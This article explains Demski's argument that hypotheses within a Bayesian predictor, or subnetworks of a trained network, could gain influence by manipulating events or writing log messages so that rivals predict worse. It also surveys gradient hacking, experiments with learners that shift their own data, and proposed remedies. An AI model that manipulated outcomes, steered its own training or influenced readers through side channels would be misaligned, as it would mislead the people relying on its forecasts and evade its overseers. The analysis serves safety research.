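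In an ordinary prediction market, a successful bet on an event with probability p returns 1/p times the stake. If the market gives an assassination a probability of 1%, an assassin who bets on it and succeeds gets back a hundred times the stake. A bodyguard who bets against it and prevents it makes a profit of about 1%. Bayes' rule changes the weights of hypotheses in the same proportions. If the mixture gave an event a probability of 1% and one hypothesis was almost certain of it, that hypothesis's weight grows almost a hundredfold if the event happens.

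One of Demski's partial remedies changes the stakes so that the assassin and the bodyguard can each double their money, whatever the value of p. If p were 1%, a person betting on the assassination would put up 99 cents and get back $1.98 if it happened or 98 cents if it didn't. Bets on rare events would no longer pay a premium. But people could still profit by causing the events, and those who predicted them without causing them would earn less than before.

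Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied payment rules that remove the incentive altogether. They showed that in the worst case, such rules cost more than ordinary ones by a factor proportional to the number of participants. Neither approach carries over directly to Demski's predictor, because a predictor that changed the reward for forecasting rare events would no longer follow Bayes' rule.

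### Myopia and partial agency

Demski's post is the last of six in a series also called *Partial Agency* (2019). By partial agency he means that a system optimizes through some of its effects on the world and not through others. In his main example, we are supposed to fix a mismatch between our beliefs and reality by changing the beliefs, although changing reality could fix it too.

Myopia is a closely related idea. A strictly myopic system chooses each output only for the sake of the next reward. A myopic forecaster would not give a bad answer today to make tomorrow's question easier, but it might still manipulate events within a single question, for instance by choosing a self-fulfilling forecast.

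Demski offers the Bayesian predictor as an example of partial agency within a single question. A hypothesis gains weight under Bayes' rule by forecasting better than the others, so weight can shift toward hypotheses that increase the mixture's loss on that question. He does not think this is the kind of myopia designers want, because the predictor manipulates events and they would want one that leaves events alone. But he takes the example as a sign that optimization can be divided into parts smaller than a single question, so a form of myopia that excludes manipulation might be possible.

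The series also includes a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a prediction machine that might learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician in the story suggests that the machine's learning algorithm need not settle on such a prophecy and could just as easily go in circles or wander forever.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, considered a machine that models the Predict-O-Matic as just another device that seems to make accurate predictions. If the machine doesn't identify that device with itself, it is less likely to choose forecasts for their effects. This defense is weaker against the Bayesian argument, which doesn't require any hypothesis to represent itself as part of a predictor. The hypotheses that forecast events best gain weight, even if they influenced those events by accident.

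### Objections to the model

Demski wrote that a hypothesis "wants" to score well relative to others. One commenter found this confusing, because in probability theory a hypothesis is just an event, which cannot want anything or print messages. Another commenter, Vaniver, read the model as a collection of programs that output both forecasts and text, with "want" as shorthand for whatever the weighting rewards. Demski agreed that a hypothesis could be code that does a variety of things, and said that hypotheses whose behavior gains them weight will tend to be the influential ones. This answers the objection, but the argument then depends on how the predictor is built, since Bayes' rule doesn't require hypotheses to be programs that can write messages.

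A commenter whom Demski calls Daniel K suggested that the side channel may be unnecessary if people or machines use the forecasts to make decisions, because hypotheses can then influence events through those decisions. Demski agreed, though he thought the results would be "more muddy" and so less useful as an illustration.

Without a side channel, however, a hypothesis's influence is tied to its weight. The mixture's forecast is a weighted average, so a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1000 can move it by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which would matter only when a decision was very close. Manipulation could therefore be even harder to start than in the version with logs.

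A commenter called Pattern raised a third objection, that the problem may come from a bad implementation, one that contains "players" where it should contain hypotheses. Pattern added that the logs are meant to help people understand the hypotheses, and that logs that did this would probably prevent manipulation. Demski asked whether a good implementation would have to do without diagnostic logs. He pointed out that even brains have side channels, such as the electrical activity that an EEG records, and repeated that the problem doesn't depend on logs. He thought the interesting question was what a good implementation would need.

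His reply doesn't address Pattern's point about transparency. If readers could tell that a message was meant to manipulate them, they might not act on it, and then the message would not help the hypothesis that produced it. But transparent logs would help less if the influence came through the forecasts themselves, because people consult a predictor so they can act on its forecasts.

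## Whether the argument applies to trained neural networks

Demski warned against applying his argument about Bayesian mixtures directly to neural networks. A mixture keeps many hypotheses and shifts weight between them, whereas gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, adjusts just one. A network's output depends on many adjustable numbers, also called weights, though in a different sense. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of these numbers would affect the network's error, or loss, on some training examples. It then adjusts them all slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, uses a small random batch of examples for each step.

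One feature of the Bayesian mixture does carry over to trained networks. Each training step compares the current network with slightly different ones on the same examples. If the network's own output has made those examples equally harder for all these networks, the comparison doesn't change, just as a common factor cancels in Bayes' rule.

Training can therefore make a network worse even if it contains no rivals. For illustration, suppose a network's only output is a forecast x, and people's reactions to it give the outcome a mean of 1 + x/2 and a variance of x². The average squared error is then

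(x/2 − 1)² + x²

The average squared error is 1 when x is 0, and it reaches its minimum of 0.8 when x is 0.4. But gradient descent treats the outcomes as fixed, so it keeps moving x toward their mean. It stops at x = 2, where the forecast equals the mean and the average squared error is 4.

This is not Demski's effect, because no hypothesis gained at another's expense here. However, he suggested two ways a single network might contain competitors.

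### Sampling nearby weights

SGD uses random batches, so the network's weights jitter during training. Demski thought this might amount to sampling many hypotheses from one region. If so, the most successful weight settings could be those that make the network manipulate events so that nearby settings do badly, even if their own loss rises too. Alignment researchers call it "gradient hacking" when a network behaves in ways that steer how training changes it.

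There is some evidence that SGD resembles Bayesian inference. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) found that how often training arrived at a given function correlated well with that function's Bayesian posterior probability. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that late in training the weights follow a posterior modified to account for some weight settings being harder to reach than others. But *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) says the stronger claim that training samples from the posterior is likely false for real networks. It notes that SGD departs from the posterior on small scales, which is a problem for an argument about nearby settings.

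Even if the match were perfect, a network would differ from a mixture because only one setting of its weights produces output at any moment, while all the hypotheses in a mixture can act at once. That setting can still produce events that suit it better than they suit neighboring settings. In the illustration, training stays at the forecast of 2 because any other forecast would do worse on the outcomes that a forecast of 2 produces. But the unpredictability of those outcomes is not why training stayed there, since it would have stopped at the same place, with a low loss, if the variance had fallen as x rose.

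### Lottery tickets

Demski's other suggestion relies on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which he took to mean that a big network works mainly like a collection of hypotheses. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) originally proposed only that a randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone, can match the whole network's accuracy with no more training steps. To find such a subnetwork, they trained the whole network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again.

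In small image-recognition networks, these "winning tickets" were often 10–20% of the original size or less. One with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With new random starting values, the same subnetwork took about two and a half times as long and ended up half a percentage point less accurate. Frankle and Carbin separately conjectured that SGD "seeks out and trains" such subnetworks, but described this as untested.

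The result did not extend directly to larger networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) applied the method to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. The subnetwork reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely better than the 73.1% from removing weights at random. Subnetworks did match full networks when their weights were reset to values from early in training instead of their initial values.

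In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) consider the evidence for winning tickets strong, but point out that nobody has a practical way to find them before training. They also quote Frankle saying in 2023 that he no longer thought people should be researching lottery tickets.

A subnetwork that could learn the task alone does not necessarily make its own forecasts inside the full network. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* observes that each neuron's output usually combines exponentially many overlapping subnetworks, so a particular subnetwork's output may not appear at any neuron. John Wentworth, in *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis*, adds that removing weights changes what the remaining neurons compute, so a subnetwork that detects dogs by itself may not respond to dogs while it is connected to the rest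 of the network.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, give an example from small networks that compute logical formulas. In one run, they kept a quarter of the untrained network's weights, chosen by their size after training. Accuracy was 85.6% before retraining and 96.3% after. They also found that features competed for crowded neurons, but these features are parts of a single computation and do not each forecast the outcome.

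Wentworth suggests replacing the subnetworks with a different kind of ticket. If a network's weights change very little during training, a linear approximation around their starting values describes the functions it can learn, and training picks one that fits the data. This brings back a large set of candidates, but they do not all run at once, so a losing candidate cannot write messages or influence events. Demski later called the assumption he needed the "ensemble learning hypothesis". In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he asks readers to suppose that big networks basically work as an ensemble of hypotheses that learning sorts through.

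### Planning or luck

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, asked in the comments on Demski's original post whether a ticket would have to plan this kind of manipulation. If making the world harder to predict through logs was so complicated that only a deceptive ticket would do it, he thought it was probably no worse than gradient hacking. If it was simple enough for a ticket to start writing to the logs at random and be selected for it, he thought it could be a serious problem in its own right.

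Another commenter, Ofer, did not see what would select a ticket that wrote random messages. Hubinger answered that the ticket would only need to predict its own random output better than other tickets could. He conceded that this works only if the logs are part of what the network has to predict. If they matter only through something complicated, such as a person reading them, the ticket that wrote them does not have this advantage.

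Vaniver suggested a case without human readers, in which a network helps choose its next training examples and its subnetworks compete for examples they do well on. He found it hard to see this as a fault, because a subnetwork that does well on real examples must contain some knowledge of the world. In his view, it would be a fault only if the network had made up the facts it was tested on, like someone winning trivia contests about a story they wrote.

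Pattern asked how parts of a network could fight, especially on a training set. Demski gave a deliberately simplified picture in which each neuron in the second-to-last layer carries the output of one ticket, and training mostly adjusts how much the network relies on each. A manipulative ticket sometimes passes on bad information and loses influence, but it gains back more by creating situations that the other tickets predict badly.

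Besides one neuron per ticket, this picture assumes that training mostly just strengthens or weakens the tickets. But Frankle and Carbin's tickets had to be trained before they performed well. Rivals in a Bayesian mixture never improve, whereas gradient descent could train a network's other parts to predict the disturbance, unless the disturbance kept changing faster than they learned.

Demski agreed that his argument is irrelevant to a training set that offers no opportunity for manipulation. It applies most directly to online learning, in which a system keeps learning from events while people use it. He added that a network might acquire its own way of learning during training, and that this could have the same problem once the network is in use.

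### A loss that depends on an ignored node

Demski also gave an example that needs no competing parts. The formula for a network's loss mentions only its output, X, but the loss really depends on an internal node, Y, as well. What matters is whether X is high or low, and whether the gap between X and Y is large or small. Training then goes around in a circle:

1. X is high and the gap is large. When X is high, the loss rewards a small gap, so the gap shrinks.
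2. X is high and the gap is small. When the gap is small, the loss rewards a low X, so X falls.
3. X is low and the gap is small. When X is low, the loss rewards a large gap, so the gap grows.
4. X is low and the gap is large. When the gap is large, the loss rewards a high X, so X rises and the cycle starts again.

A fifth condition stops the network from settling in the middle. When both values are middling, the loss rewards X for being less so.

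Demski calls the example extremely artificial, and it doesn't quite work as stated. If the loss were a fixed function of X and Y, it would have to fall at each of the four steps and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. The example makes sense only if "rewards" means the direction in which training pushes at that moment, and if an influence that training ignores changes the direction of the next push.

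A simpler loop, also hypothetical, has the same result. Suppose people read Y and their reactions make the correct answer for X 1 when Y is low and 0 when Y is high. X and Y depend on the same weights, so they rise and fall together. Training raises X toward 1, which also raises Y until the correct answer becomes 0. Training then lowers X, and Y falls with it until the correct answer returns to 1. The network never settles, even though each step reduces the error on the latest answer.

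### Experiments with learners that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners would exploit their influence over their own data. In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best forecast for both was zero. But if it forecast above 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying on the next step and became easy to predict. A learner that exploited this accepted a larger error on the current step to reduce its error on the next.

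The other test was a prisoner's dilemma that the learner played against its own previous move. Its rewards were:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediate reward than cooperating, but a learner that always defects averages −1/2, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues counted cooperation as a failure because they had set the learners to maximize only their immediate reward.

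Ordinary learners almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often failed with this training, because selection between learners favored delayed benefits that each learner's own training did not reward.

The failure also occurred without selection. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, failed the dilemma in three of five runs without any population, cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its last move, so its cooperative moves usually followed other cooperative moves, and this made cooperation look better than it was.

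Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner comes next. It brought behavior close to that of ordinary learners in both tests, although with ten learners and selection at every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. The remedy works because selection depends on relative success, and a cooperator now helps its competitors without gaining on them. If every learner defects, they all earn −1/2 when they could have earned 0. This resembles the spread of sons in group B, except that here the designers wanted the outcome, and each learner's own training already pushed it toward defecting.

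Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. In this simulation, showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked the recommendations visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and more. At equal accuracy, population-based training changed interests more than training without it only when accuracy was above 60%.

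These experiments test whether a learner exploits its influence, not whether rival hypotheses harm a predictor they share. In the prediction test, learners gained by making the future easier to predict, whereas Demski's manipulator gains by making the future harder for rival hypotheses to predict.

### Recent work on forecasts that change outcomes

Since then, research on influential forecasts has mostly been called "performative prediction". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, its use changes the data, and they have to fit it again. In a case from *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a lender refuses a loan because a model predicts insolvency, and the refusal makes insolvency more likely. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove limits on how wrong a model can be about a population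 that reacts to it. In their worst case, the people in the model's sample behave as it predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate when its developers check it against the sample.

This work usually concerns the effects of a single model. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) comes closer to Demski's setting, because it defines a class of hypotheses that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts. Such a hypothesis can describe a world that reacts to the predictor, but it is only a probability distribution and has no logs it can write to.

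*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, 2020) studies a forecaster that weights two experts by their past performance, much as a Bayesian mixture does. A malicious expert that chooses each round whether to tell the truth can cause the forecaster extra losses through false advice, without changing the events. There seems to be no published experiment, with either a mixture or a neural network, in which hypotheses gained influence over a shared predictor by making events harder for their rivals to forecast.

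Relative scoring causes the problem in Demski's argument, but it can also be a remedy. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers predictors that forecast the result of each possible action before someone chooses one. If the predictors compete for accuracy in a zero-sum game, they have no incentive to influence the choice. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate the choice, even when the environment rewarded doing so. Zero-sum training also stopped manipulation in models that had already learned it, and did so faster and more completely than removing the reward. The remedy seems to depend on the predictors being about equally well informed. Demski's manipulator knows more than its rivals about the events it causes, so a relative score would still reward it for causing them.

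*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a Bayesian system and argues that hypotheses with hidden goals would do badly in it. Describing a goal makes a hypothesis longer, and ten extra bits reduce its prior by a factor of 1,024. Pursuing the goal would also tend to make its predictions worse. But the penalty for length applies only once, and a manipulative hypothesis whose odds double every round would make up for ten bits in ten rounds. The claim about predictions assumes that a hidden goal cannot improve them, which is false if the hypothesis can cause the events it predicts.
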